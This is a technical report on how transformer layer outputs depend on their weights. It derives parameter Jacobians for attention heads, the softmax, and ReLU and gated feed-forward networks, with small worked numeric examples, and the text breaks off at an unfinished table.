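# Derivatives of Transformer Layers with Respect to Their Weights, and Their Use in Interpretability and Training Dynamics

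## Transformer layers and derivatives with respect to weights

A transformer is a neural network made of many layers with the same structure, and almost every current language model is one. A layer's output depends on activations, which change with the input text, and on weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The derivative of the output with respect to the weights measures how the output would change if a weight changed slightly and the input stayed the same.

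Training uses derivatives with respect to weights at every step. Researchers also study these derivatives to explain why transformers train well or badly, and in the hope of working out which weights do which job. The second goal is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations, meaning its activations and the parameters, or weights, that produce them. The field's best-known tools are for analyzing activations, but researchers can use derivatives with respect to weights to study the same computations through the parameters.

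### What a layer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers. These vectors form the rows of a matrix X, where row x_i belongs to the token at position i. Each position keeps one vector throughout the network, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Its width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

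A layer makes two additions to the stream, first from attention and then from a feed-forward network:

```
X′     = X  + Attention(X)
output = X′ + FeedForward(X′)
```

Attention is the only place in the layer where one token can affect another. An attention head multiplies every token vector by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. The inner product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by √d_k (d_k is the length of a query), is a score for how much token i should draw on token j. The softmax function exponentiates the scores for token i and divides them by their sum, which yields positive numbers a_ij that add up to one. In language models of the usual kind, positions after i get zero. The head then averages the value vectors using the a_ij and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O:

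```
A = softmax( X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_k )
head output = A X W_V W_O
```

The a_ij are activations, since the head computes them afresh for every input, although papers often call them "attention weights". The head's weights are the four W matrices. W_Q and W_K determine which tokens a position draws on, while W_V and W_O determine what information it receives from them. A layer has several heads, and textbooks usually describe their outputs as being concatenated and then multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to adding up the outputs of independent heads, so one can differentiate one head's output without looking at the others.

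The feed-forward network treats each position separately. It multiplies the token vector x, which has width d, by a matrix W_1 to get a wider vector, typically of width 4d. It then applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry (the classical choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix W_2 to return to width d. Its update is therefore σ(x W_1) W_2.

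These formulas omit normalisation, which rescales each token vector to a standard size, either before attention and the feed-forward network or, in the original design, after each addition to the stream. Theoretical work tends to leave it out. Elhage and colleagues justify this by merging normalisation into the neighbouring weights, except for a scale factor that varies with the input. This is a reasonable shortcut for tracing which component added what to the stream, but it is less reasonable for derivatives, because changing an earlier weight also changes the scale factor.

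Recent models also differ from the classical layer in ways that Barez and colleagues list. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values, and the feed-forward network is gated. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Most published derivations still start from the classical layer.

### The parameter Jacobian of a single matrix

The simplest case keeps one weight matrix and one vector, y = Wx, with x as a column. Written out, y_i is the sum over j of W_ij x_j. The derivative of y_i with respect to W_ij is therefore x_j, and the derivative of y_i with respect to a weight in any other row is zero. With numbers:

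```
W = | 2  1 |     x = | 4 |     y = | 13 |
    | 0  3 |         | 5 |         | 15 |
```

There are two outputs and four weights, hence eight derivatives. To arrange them in an ordinary matrix, one flattens W into a list, row by row: (W_11, W_12, W_21, W_22), which is (2, 1, 0, 3). The parameter Jacobian is the matrix with one row per output number and one column per weight:

```
| 4  5  0  0 |
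| 0  0  4  5 |
```

The input x appears once for each output, shifted along. Patterns like this have a compact notation, the Kronecker product ⊗, which replaces every entry of the first matrix by that entry times the whole second matrix:

```
| 2  1 |   | 1  1 |   | 2  2  1  1 |
| 0  3 | ⊗ | 0  1 | = | 0  2  0  1 |
                      | 0  0  3  3 |
                      | 0  0  0  3 |
```

In this notation the parameter Jacobian of y = Wx is I ⊗ xᵀ, where I is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and xᵀ is x written as a row. It is a special case of a rule used often in this subject, that the derivative of a product PWR with respect to W is P ⊗ Rᵀ. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule to differentiate attention. The rule holds because the entry of PWR in row i and column j is a sum of terms P_ik W_kl R_lj, so its derivative with respect to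 W_kl is P_ik R_lj, and the Kronecker product lists these numbers in the right order. Setting P = I and R = x gives the example above. For a whole sequence with tokens as rows, the product is XW and the rule gives X ⊗ I.

The order of the Kronecker factors depends on how one flattens the matrices. *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019) stacks columns in its derivations, but notes that many programming languages store arrays row by row. The choice affects how the formulas are written, not the derivatives themselves. For the value weights, Noci and colleagues get AX ⊗ I, whereas Saratchandran and Lucey (2026) write I ⊗ AX in *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance*. Each formula is correct under its own convention. From here on, this report flattens matrices row by row.

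### Four derivatives that are easy to confuse

Training needs a single number to minimise, the loss. Suppose the target for y is (12, 17) and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The errors are 1 and −2, so the loss is 2.5. The small example now has four different derivatives:

| Object | Derivative of what, with respect to what | Shape | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Jacobian | outputs, by weights | outputs × weights | rows (4, 5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 5) |
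| Input Jacobian | outputs, by inputs | outputs × inputs | W itself |
| Loss gradient | loss, by weights | one number per weight | (4, 5, −8, −10) |
| Hessian | loss, by weights, twice | weights × weights | two diagonal blocks with rows (16, 20) and (20, 25), zeros elsewhere |

The loss gradient is the sum of the parameter Jacobian's rows, each multiplied by the corresponding error. Here, that is 1 times the first row plus −2 times the second. This step discards information, so a weight may have a large effect on the output but a loss gradient near zero because the errors are small or their contributions cancel.

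If W_12 rises from 1 to 1.1, y_1 rises by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, to 13.5, and y_2 doesn't change, because the W_12 column of the parameter Jacobian has a 5 for y_1 and a 0 for y_2. The loss gradient's entry for W_12 is also 5, so to first order the loss should rise by 0.5, to 3.0. It actually rises to 3.125. The extra 0.125 is the second-order term, ½ × 25 × 0.1², where 25 is the Hessian's diagonal entry for W_12.

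In this example, y is linear in W, so the Hessian is just the parameter Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian. Attention is not linear in W_Q and W_K, so the Hessian with respect to those weights has an additional part, which *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derives for a single attention layer.

The literature uses these names inconsistently. Noci and colleagues call the parameter Jacobian of attention its "gradients". *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) uses "the self-attention Jacobian" to mean the input Jacobian, while Saratchandran and Lucey, and *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026), use the Jacobian of attention to mean the derivative with respect to W_Q, W_K and W_V. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026), a paper about consciousness, has the clearest usage. It defines both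 an input Jacobian and a parameter Jacobian, and distinguishes them because they play different roles.

Many readers will know the word from the "Jacobian lens". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, averages the input Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one over token positions and a thousand prompts, and uses the average to list the words that an activation disposes the model to produce. The weights never vary there, so the lens answers a different question. (An average Jacobian also need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*.)

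### Why derive formulas when software can differentiate

Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX compute all of these derivatives automatically, and exactly up to rounding. In *Deep learning for pedestrians*, Boué (2025) still derives every weight gradient of a small GPT-like network by hand, arguing that trying to differentiate a network immediately exposes any gap in one's understanding of how it computes its output.

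Research provides a stronger reason to derive the closed form. Software returns numbers for one input and one setting of the weights, which in the example would be two rows of fours, fives and zeros. The closed form, I ⊗ xᵀ, covers every input and shows properties that no number of runs could fully establish. The derivative does not depend on W, it doubles when x doubles, and it is zero only if x is zero.

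In an attention layer, if all the tokens in a sequence have become the same vector, the derivatives with respect to W_Q and W_K are zero, because the average of identical vectors is the same whatever the attention weights a_ij are. Noci and colleagues prove a version of this for networks at the start of training, under the simplifying assumption that every token attends equally to all tokens. Their formulas also imply that, under this assumption, doubling every token vector doubles the derivative with respect to W_V and multiplies the derivative with respect to W_Q by eight.

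The parameter Jacobian can also be very large. With a sequence of 1,000 tokens and a square weight matrix of width 4,096, there are about 4.1 million output numbers and 16.8 million weights, so the Jacobian has about 69 trillion entries. As *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains, software avoids storing the Jacobian by computing only its products with vectors. Training requires only these products, but they are not enough for someone who wants a property of the whole matrix.

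Saratchandran and Lucey studied the Jacobian's condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector, because a high value can slow down gradient-based training. Computing the Jacobian at every training step took too much computation, so they used its closed form to derive an upper bound that depends on the condition numbers of W_Q, W_K and W_V. They lowered those by adding a fixed matrix to each, which takes little computation. In an image model, the Jacobian's measured condition number also fell, which the bound alone did not guarantee. The modified models performed better in experiments, but they have not proved that the method speeds up training.

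Explicit formulas are also used to derive further results. Ormaniec and colleagues differentiated the parameter Jacobians that Noci and colleagues had derived to get the Hessian. *Multi-Layer Transformers Gradient Can be Approximated in Almost Linear Time* (2024) uses closed forms to design a faster gradient algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) and *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) use them in proofs about training. The second of these uses them to find weight settings where the loss gradient is nearly zero and learning can stall.

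These analytical results rely on simplifications. Saratchandran and Lucey drop normalisation, Noci and colleagues assume uniform attention for their main results, and Ormaniec and colleagues treat one layer with a squared loss. Automatic differentiation doesn't need these simplifications, so it is the natural way to check a formula. Both Noci and colleagues and Saratchandran and Lucey compare their theory with measurements on networks.

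These derivatives can be used to study both sensitivity and learning. They show which weight blocks change the output most when adjusted slightly, and on which inputs. They also help predict the effect of a training step. Gradient descent moves the weights against the loss gradient, and the parameter Jacobian then determines, to first order, how the outputs change on the training input and on every other input.

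The remaining question of which weights implement which behaviour is harder, as the small example shows. W_11 is 2 and contributes 8 of the 13 in y_1, while W_21 is 0 and contributes nothing to y_2. Yet the derivative of y_1 with respect to W_11 and the derivative of y_2 with respect to W_21 are both 4. The parameter Jacobian measures the effect of changing a weight, which here is the same for a weight that supplies most of an output and one that supplies none.

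## The derivative of an attention head with respect to its weight matrices

Two of an attention head's four weight matrices, W_V and W_O, multiply a weighted average of the tokens, so their derivatives look much like the derivative of y = Wx with respect to W. The other two, W_Q and W_K, set the weights in that average. Their derivatives go through the softmax and contain a covariance, which measures the spread of the tokens around their attention-weighted mean.

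For the derivation it helps to follow one position at a time. Let x_i be the vector of token i written as a column (it is a row of X), and let m_i be the average of the token vectors under the attention of position i:

```
m_i      = Σ_j a_ij x_j
output_i = W_Oᵀ W_Vᵀ m_i
```

The second line is just row i of A X W_V W_O, turned into a column.

### A head with one number per token

Suppose that each token is a single number and that the sequence is 1, 3. The four weight matrices are then single numbers too. Take w_q = 0.5 and w_k = w_v = w_o = 1. Queries and keys have length one, so d_k = 1 and the division by √d_k does nothing. At the second token the head computes:

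```
query       0.5 × 3 = 1.5
keys        1  and  3
scores      1.5 × 1 = 1.5   and   1.5 × 3 = 4.5
attention   0.0474  and  0.9526
mean        0.0474 × 1 + 0.9526 × 3 = 2.905
output      2.905
```

The softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is 3 here, so the first token gets 1/(1 + e³) = 0.0474 of the attention. The second token mostly attends to itself, and the output is close to 3.

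### Value and output weights

The attention matrix A does not contain W_V, so the output is linear in W_V. If W_V changes by a matrix E, the output at position i changes by W_Oᵀ Eᵀ m_i. This is exact for a change of any size. In the flattened form, the rule for PWR with P = AX and R = W_O gives

```
∂output / ∂W_V = AX ⊗ W_Oᵀ
```

With W_V and W_O merged into one matrix, as in the work of Noci and colleagues, this reduces to the AX ⊗ I given earlier. It is the Jacobian of y = Wx again, with m_i in place of x. The output weights follow in the same way, with P = A X W_V and nothing on the right:

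```
∂output / ∂W_O = A X W_V ⊗ I
```

In the example, the derivative of the output with respect to w_v is the mean, 2.905. The derivative with respect to w_o is w_v times the mean, which is also 2.905.

These two blocks depend on the tokens only through their attention-weighted mean. The sequence 2.905, 2.905 has the same value derivative as the sequence 1, 3, although the head averages two identical numbers in the first and puts most of its weight on one of two different numbers in the second.

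The attention-weighted mean also appears in the loss gradient. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) studies a head that predicts a class directly, with a single matrix for the product of value and output weights. For one training example, the negative gradient for the row of that matrix for class k is the attention-weighted mean multiplied by 1 − p_k if k is the correct class and by −p_k otherwise, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Gradient descent therefore moves the row for the correct class in the direction of the current mean and the other rows in the opposite direction.

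### The derivative of the softmax

W_Q and W_K affect the output only through the attention scores, so we next need the derivative of the attention with respect to the scores. The attention of one position is a vector p with entries p_j = exp(s_j)/Z, where s_j is a score and Z is the sum of all the exponentials. *Transformer Forward and Backward Passes*, an undated set of informal notes, finds the derivative by working out how a small change in the input changes the output, which is also the easiest way to understand it.

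Raise one score s_k by a small amount δ. Its exponential grows by the fraction δ, and Z grows by the fraction p_k δ, because exp(s_k) makes up the fraction p_k of the sum. Every p_j therefore shrinks by the fraction p_k δ, and p_k also gains the fraction δ:

```
change in p_k =  p_k (1 − p_k) δ
change in p_j = −p_j p_k δ          for every other j
```

Collected in a matrix, this is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the attention weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the second token in the example it is

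```
|  0.045  −0.045 |
| −0.045   0.045 |
```

Each row of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero because adding the same constant to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. The weights always sum to one, so any attention one token gains has to come from the others.

The entries also limit how strongly the scores can affect the attention. Yudin and colleagues prove that this matrix multiplies the length of any vector by at most one half. The largest factor reaches one half when two tokens each have half of the attention. In the example, it is 0.090.

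The scores of position i affect only the attention of position i, so the derivative of A with respect to all the scores in a sequence is block-diagonal, with one such matrix per position.

### Query and key weights

Now I change W_Q by E and follow the effect forward. From here on, I omit the factor W_Oᵀ that multiplies each formula from the left.

The query of token i changes by Eᵀ x_i. Its score for token j is the inner product of that query with the key W_Kᵀ x_j, divided by √d_k, so the score changes by

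```
r_j = x_jᵀ W_K Eᵀ x_i / √d_k
```

By the softmax derivative, a_ij changes by a_ij (r_j − r̄), where r̄ is the attention-weighted average of the r_j. A token gains attention if its score rises by more than the average, and loses attention if it rises by less, even though the score itself went up. The mean m_i then changes by

```
Σ_j a_ij (r_j − r̄) x_j  =  Σ_j a_ij (r_j − r̄) (x_j − m_i)
```

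Subtracting m_i on the right is harmless because the changes in attention add up to zero. And since r_j is linear in x_j, the difference r_j − r̄ equals (x_j − m_i)ᵀ W_K Eᵀ x_i / √d_k. Substituting this leaves a sum that depends only on the attention and the tokens:

```
C_i = Σ_j a_ij (x_j − m_i)(x_j − m_i)ᵀ
```

This is the attention-weighted covariance. It is the ordinary covariance matrix of the token vectors, except that each token counts in proportion to the attention it receives from position i. Multiplying by W_Vᵀ gives the change in the output:

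```
W_Q changes by E:   output_i changes by  W_Vᵀ C_i W_K Eᵀ x_i / √d_k
```

For the key weights only the second step is different. If W_K changes by E, the score for token j changes by x_jᵀ E W_Qᵀ x_i / √d_k, and the rest of the argument goes through as before:

```
W_K changes by E:   output_i changes by  W_Vᵀ C_i E W_Qᵀ x_i / √d_k
```

Both formulas hold to first order, unlike the one for W_V.

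In the example, C at the second token is 0.0474 × 0.9526 × (3 − 1)² = 0.181. The query derivative is w_v × C × w_k × 3 = 0.542 and the key derivative is w_v × C × w_q × 3 = 0.271. Each weight's derivative has the other weight as a factor, and w_q is half of w_k, so the key derivative is half the query derivative.

In the query case, raising w_q from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the query from 1.50 to 1.53 and the two scores by 0.03 and 0.09. The attention-weighted average of the two score increases is 0.0872, so the first score rises by 0.0572 less than the average and the second by 0.0028 more. Multiplying these differences by the attention weights gives −0.0027 and +0.0027, so 0.0027 of the attention moves from the token 1 to the token 3. The mean rises by 2 × 0.0027 = 0.0054, or 0.542 × 0.01. Rerunning the head with w_q = 0.51 gives a rise of 0.0053, which is slightly smaller because the softmax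 flattens as the second token takes more of the attention.

The approximation quickly becomes inaccurate for larger changes. Setting w_q to zero lowers the output by 0.905, from 2.905 to 2, but the derivative predicts a drop of 0.271.

### Why a covariance appears

A head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. Changing W_Q or W_K leaves those vectors unchanged and only shifts attention between tokens, so the output changes only if the tokens that gain attention differ from those that lose it. The change in output is determined by the covariance, under the current attention weights, between the tokens and the changes in their scores. Since the score changes are a linear function of the tokens, this covariance equals the tokens' covariance matrix, C_i, times the coefficients of that function.

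A slightly different grouping shows which tokens have to differ in what. The product W_Vᵀ C_i W_K is the attention-weighted covariance between values and keys:

```
W_Vᵀ C_i W_K = Σ_j a_ij (v_j − v̄_i)(k_j − k̄_i)ᵀ
```

Here v_j and k_j are the value and key of token j, and the bars mark their attention-weighted means. *Echo* (2026) derives this matrix as the exact derivative of a head's output with respect to its query vector, and writes it as Vᵀ S K / √d_k, where S is the softmax derivative. If all the attended tokens have the same value, moving attention between them doesn't change the output. If they all have the same key, changing the query shifts all the scores equally, so the attention weights stay the same.

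*Echo* also bounds the rank of this matrix, the number of independent directions in which a change in the query can move the output. With T tokens, the rank is at most T − 1, whatever the dimension of the value vectors. With two tokens, changing W_Q or W_K can therefore only move the output along the line between the two value vectors.

The covariance also appears in derivatives with respect to inputs. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) finds it when differentiating an attention average with respect to the attending token, with the weights fixed. This is because any derivative taken through the scores includes the same softmax derivative, multiplied by the tokens on both sides.

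By contrast, the value and output blocks contain no covariance, because the value and output matrices don't affect the attention scores. Ormaniec and colleagues note that the value Jacobian depends on the mean of the attention distribution (its first moment), while the query and key Jacobians depend on its covariance (its second central moment).

### The same result in matrix form

Papers usually write the derivative for all positions at once, and the covariance is then hard to see. Noci and colleagues give the query block as a product of three matrices:

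```
∂output / ∂W_Q = (I ⊗ W_Vᵀ Xᵀ) · ∂A/∂M · (X ⊗ X W_K) / √d_k
```

M is the matrix of scores. Read from right to left, the factors follow the steps of the derivation above. The rightmost factor comes from applying the PWR rule to X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ, and turns a change in W_Q into changes in the scores. The middle factor is the block-diagonal softmax derivative. The leftmost factor turns changes in attention into changes in the output.

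Ormaniec and colleagues regroup the same product so that everything depending on the tokens and the attention sits in one matrix, which they call Z_1:

```
∂output / ∂W_Q = (I ⊗ W_Vᵀ) · Z_1 · (I ⊗ W_K) / √d_k

Z_1 = (I ⊗ Xᵀ) · ∂A/∂M · (X ⊗ X)
```

The part of Z_1 that belongs to position i is x_iᵀ ⊗ C_i. To check this, write a_i for the attention of position i as a column and multiply out:

```
Xᵀ (diag(a_i) − a_i a_iᵀ) X  =  Σ_j a_ij x_j x_jᵀ − m_i m_iᵀ  =  C_i
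```

Stacking these parts gives Z_1 = X * M_2 in their paper, where M_2 is the stack of covariances and * is the Khatri-Rao product, a Kronecker product taken block by block.

If we replace W_Q W_Kᵀ with a single matrix and drop the scaling by √d_k, then Z_1 is the derivative of the averaged tokens AX with respect to that matrix. The factors containing W_K and W_V only convert this derivative into the derivative of the output with respect to W_Q.

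The rows of the Jacobian for one position are short enough to read:

```
∂output_i / ∂W_Q = x_iᵀ ⊗ W_Vᵀ C_i W_K / √d_k
∂output_i / ∂W_K = W_Vᵀ C_i ⊗ x_iᵀ W_Q / √d_k
```

The Kronecker factors are in a different order for the keys because W_K enters the scores transposed. Papers that keep the same order need an extra permutation, the commutation matrix, which turns the flattened W_K into the flattened W_Kᵀ. Readers can mostly ignore this matrix because it only reorders entries.

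Noci and colleagues assume uniform attention, which makes all the C_i the same matrix C and reduces the whole query block to X ⊗ W_Vᵀ C W_K / √d_k. When attention varies between positions, each position has its own covariance, and the block for the whole sequence generally can't be written as a single Kronecker product.

*Conditioned Initialization for Attention* has the Kronecker factors in the opposite order because it flattens matrices column by column. It also leaves out the division by √d_k, so its query and key blocks are √d_k times larger for the same attention matrix.

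### When the query and key derivatives vanish

C_i is zero exactly when all the tokens that receive attention are the same vector. This can happen because the tokens are identical, or because only one of them receives any attention. The example shows both cases, always read at the second token:

| Tokens | w_q | Attention | Value derivative | Query derivative | Key derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
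| 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.047, 0.953 | 2.905 | 0.542 | 0.271 |
| 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0.0025, 0.9975 | 2.995 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 0.000006, 0.999994 | 3.000 | 0.00007 | 0.00015 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With tokens 3 and 3 the output is 3 however the head divides its attention. The query and key derivatives are exactly zero for every choice of weights, while the value derivative is as large as ever. (When this happens to a whole sequence inside a network it is called rank collapse.)

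When the tokens are 1 and 3 and w_q grows, the attention saturates, meaning that nearly all of it goes to one token. The derivatives approach zero but never reach it. The derivative with respect to the key weight has w_q as a factor, but it still shrinks because the covariance decreases exponentially in w_q. *Echo* states as a corollary of its formula that softmax saturation suppresses the gradient that reaches the query.

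A weight with a small derivative can still be important, as a saturated head shows. At w_q = 2, the query weight's derivative is only 0.00007, but the head gives almost no attention to the first token because of this weight, and setting it to zero would change the output from 3 to 2.

The last row of the table has w_q = 0, which gives both tokens the same score. The query derivative is at its largest in the table, but the key derivative is zero. This is because the query is zero, not because of the covariance, so every score stays at zero whatever the keys are.

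The derivative with respect to the query weights depends on the spread of the attended tokens, not on the norm of the softmax derivative, so a bound on the softmax alone can mislead when attention is uniform. Yudin and colleagues conclude that the gradient vanishes for uniform attention as well as for attention on a single token. With equal attention on n tokens, the softmax derivative stretches a vector by at most a factor of 1/n, so each single score does lose its influence as the sequence grows. But a change in W_Q moves all n scores together, and the effects add up. For example, if half of the n tokens are 1 and half are 3, with w_q = 0, the covariance is 1 for every n, and the query derivative at a token with value 3 is always 3. This result agrees with Ormaniec and colleagues, who expect the query and key weights to contribute most to the loss's curvature when attention is widely dispersed.

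The tokens appear three times in the formula for the query derivative, once as x_i and twice in C_i, so doubling every token multiplies the derivative by eight if the attention stays fixed. Unless the attention is uniform, however, doubling the tokens also changes the attention, and saturation can then shrink the derivative. In the example, doubling the tokens to 2 and 6 widens the gap between their scores from 3 to 12, and the query derivative falls from 0.542 to about 0.0006.

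### From the Jacobian to the loss gradient

The loss gradient weights these blocks by the derivative of the loss with respect to the head's output. With u_i for that derivative at position i, again as a column, the entry-by-entry sums in *Multi-Layer Transformers Gradient Can be Approximated in Almost Linear Time* become:

```
value:   Σ_i  m_i u_iᵀ
query:   Σ_i  x_i u_iᵀ W_Vᵀ C_i W_K / √d_k
key:     Σ_i  C_i W_V u_i x_iᵀ W_Q / √d_k
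```

Each is a matrix of the same shape as the weights it belongs to.

Software computes these derivatives by working backwards from the output, without computing C_i, and the intermediate results can be interpreted too. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) gives the first two. The loss gradient for the value vector of token j is Σ_i a_ij u_i, so each position i that attends to token j contributes its error u_i in proportion to the attention weight a_ij. The loss gradient for a_ij is b_ij = u_iᵀ v_j, which is positive if adding more of token j's value vector to the output at position i would raise the loss.

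The b_ij treat each attention weight as if it could change alone. The softmax doesn't allow that, and the gradient for the score, before the scaling by √d_k, corrects for it:

```
∂loss / ∂s_ij = a_ij (b_ij − Σ_k a_ik b_ik)
```

The sign of the loss gradient for token j's score depends on whether b_j is above or below the attention-weighted average of b. In the example, let the target be 2 and the loss half the squared error. The error u is 0.905, and b is 0.905 for the first token and 2.715 for the second. Both are positive, so increasing either attention weight on its own would raise the loss. The scores shift attention between the tokens, however, and the first token's b is below the average of 2.630 while the second's is above it, so the score gradients are −0.082 and +0.082. Gradient descent will raise the first token's score and lower the second's, which pulls the output down from 2.905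 towards 2. Multiplying the score gradients by the keys 1 and 3, adding the products, and multiplying the sum by the token x_2 = 3 gives a loss gradient of 0.491 for w_q. The Jacobian route gives the same result, 0.905 × 0.542 = 0.491.

The average in the formula also takes little computation, because it equals the inner product of u_i with the head's output at position i. *Transformer Forward and Backward Passes* points this out while deriving a form suited to FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. The centring that appears as a covariance in the closed form therefore needs only one number per position. *Reversed Attention* (2024) works backward through GPT-style attention layers in the same order, from the output matrix through the values to the queries.

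### Masks, several heads, rotary encoding and shared keys

Causal masking, which prevents a token from attending to later ones, does not change the formulas. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* defines the masked softmax with a sum that stops at position i, and m_i and C_i are then computed over the same tokens. The mask has the largest effect at the start of a sequence. The first token can attend only to itself, so its covariance is zero and its output doesn't depend on W_Q or W_K. In the example, the first token has a value derivative of 1 and query and key derivatives of 0. Without the mask, it would attend to both tokens, and the three derivatives would be 2.462, 0.786 and 0.393. The second token's derivatives are the same with or without the mask because it is the last token.

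The outputs of multiple heads add up, so the layer's full Jacobian is the heads' blocks set side by side, each with its own attention and its own C_i. Ormaniec and colleagues compare a head's value and output weights to a two-layer linear network with input AX. This structure is why the W_V block contains W_O and vice versa.

Rotary position encoding changes more. Many current models use it to tell the head where tokens are: they rotate each query and key, two coordinates at a time, by an angle proportional to the position. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens. (Rotation needs at least two coordinates, so the one-number head has no rotary version.) Let R_i be the rotation for position i. For the query weights the covariance between values and keys survives, with rotated keys:

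```
W_Q changes by E:
output_i changes by  Σ_j a_ij (v_j − v̄_i)(R_j k_j − κ_i)ᵀ R_i Eᵀ x_i / √d_k
```

where κ_i is the attention-weighted mean of the rotated keys. Since every key has its own rotation, W_K no longer factors out, and C_i alone is not enough to compute the derivative. For the key weights, the rotation ends up on the other side of E:

```
W_K changes by E:
output_i changes by  Σ_j a_ij (v_j − v̄_i) x_jᵀ E R_jᵀ R_i W_Qᵀ x_i / √d_k
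```

The derivative is still zero in both cases when the tokens are identical, because rotary encoding does not change the values and v_j − v̄_i is zero for every token. Rotary encoding does, however, generally allow a change in W_Q to move attention between tokens with equal keys but different values, which was impossible without the rotation, because their keys differ once rotated.

In models where a group of heads shares keys and values, such as Llama 3, each head still has its own W_Q, so the query block is unchanged. The shared W_K and W_V affect the output through every head in the group, so their derivatives are sums over those heads. The terms in these sums can cancel. A second head added to the example, with w_q = −0.5 and the same w_k and w_v as the first, puts 0.953 of its attention on the token 1. Its covariance is again 0.181, and its key derivative is −0.271. The two key derivatives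 sum to zero, although neither is zero. The value derivatives, 2.905 and 1.095, sum to 4.

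## Feed-forward weights, normalisation and the path to the model's output

The derivatives of the two feed-forward matrices, W_1 and W_2, are simpler than those of the query and key weights because their effect on the layer's output doesn't pass through a softmax. For both feed-forward and attention weights, however, the derivative of the model's final output also depends on how the change passes through every normalisation step and every later layer.

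### The two feed-forward matrices

It is easiest to look at one neuron at a time. Neuron j has a column of W_1 as its input weights, in_j, and a row of W_2 as its output weights, out_j. For a token vector x:

```
h_j    = x · in_j
output = Σ_j σ(h_j) out_j
```

The number h_j is the neuron's pre-activation and σ(h_j) is its activation. The output is linear in out_j, so the derivative of an output entry with respect to the matching entry of out_j is just the activation σ(h_j). The input weights act through the activation function. If in_j changes by a small vector e, then h_j changes by x · e, the activation changes by σ′(h_j) times that, and the output changes by

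```
σ′(h_j) (x · e) out_j
```

The derivative with respect to an input weight is the product of an entry of the token vector, the slope of the activation function, and the neuron's output weights.

The one-number head from the previous section gives an example. At the second token its output is 2.905, which the layer adds to the token 3, so 5.905 enters the feed-forward network. Take two ReLU neurons with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 0.5 and 2:

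| Neuron | Pre-activation | Activation | Derivative, output weight | Derivative, input weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.905 | 5.905 | 5.905 | 2.953 |
| 2 | −5.905 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second neuron is inactive, and both of its derivatives are exactly zero. The output weight's derivative is zero because the activation is zero, and the input weight's is zero because ReLU is flat below zero. For this token, changing the output weight alone would have no effect, however large the change. Raising the input weight from −1 to −0.1 also does nothing, but raising it to 0.1 activates the neuron and adds 1.18 to the output, which can't be predicted from the derivative. On a token with a negative value, the second neuron would be active and the first would have zero derivatives.

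For a whole sequence, the two blocks are

```
∂output / ∂W_2 = σ(X W_1) ⊗ I
∂output / ∂W_1 = (I ⊗ W_2ᵀ) · D · (X ⊗ I)
```

Here X holds the vectors that enter the feed-forward network, and D is a diagonal matrix with the slope σ′ for every token and neuron. Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Curvature Gap*, derive both blocks for ReLU, where D contains only ones and zeros. (Their printed theorem tests the sign of the network's input to decide which entries are one, but the derivation requires the sign of the pre-activations.)

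With ReLU, doubling a token vector doubles both blocks. The derivative with respect to the query weights is much more sensitive to token scale, growing eightfold if the attention stays fixed.

### Gated layers

Most current models use a gated feed-forward network instead, and SwiGLU is still the most common kind according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that have it. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights. One produces a gate value, the other an "up" value, and the neuron's activation is their product after the gate value has gone through a smooth function called SiLU:

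```
output  = ( SiLU(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up ) W_down
SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)
```

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and sigmoid(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The product rule gives the derivatives. Write gate_j and up_j for the two values at neuron j, and out_j for its row of W_down:

```
output weights:   SiLU(gate_j) up_j
up weights:       x · SiLU(gate_j) · out_j
gate weights:     x · SiLU′(gate_j) up_j · out_j
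```

The slope SiLU′(z) is sigmoid(z) + SiLU(z)(1 − sigmoid(z)). *Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a library of GPU programs for training language models, uses this form. *Spike No More* (2023) writes the same two input branches as diagonal matrices multiplied by the output matrix.

For the up weights, the gate takes the place of the ReLU slope. It varies continuously, so a neuron is rarely off altogether. With a token of 2 and an output weight of 0.5, the three derivatives are:

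| Gate value | Up value | Output weight | Up weight | Gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
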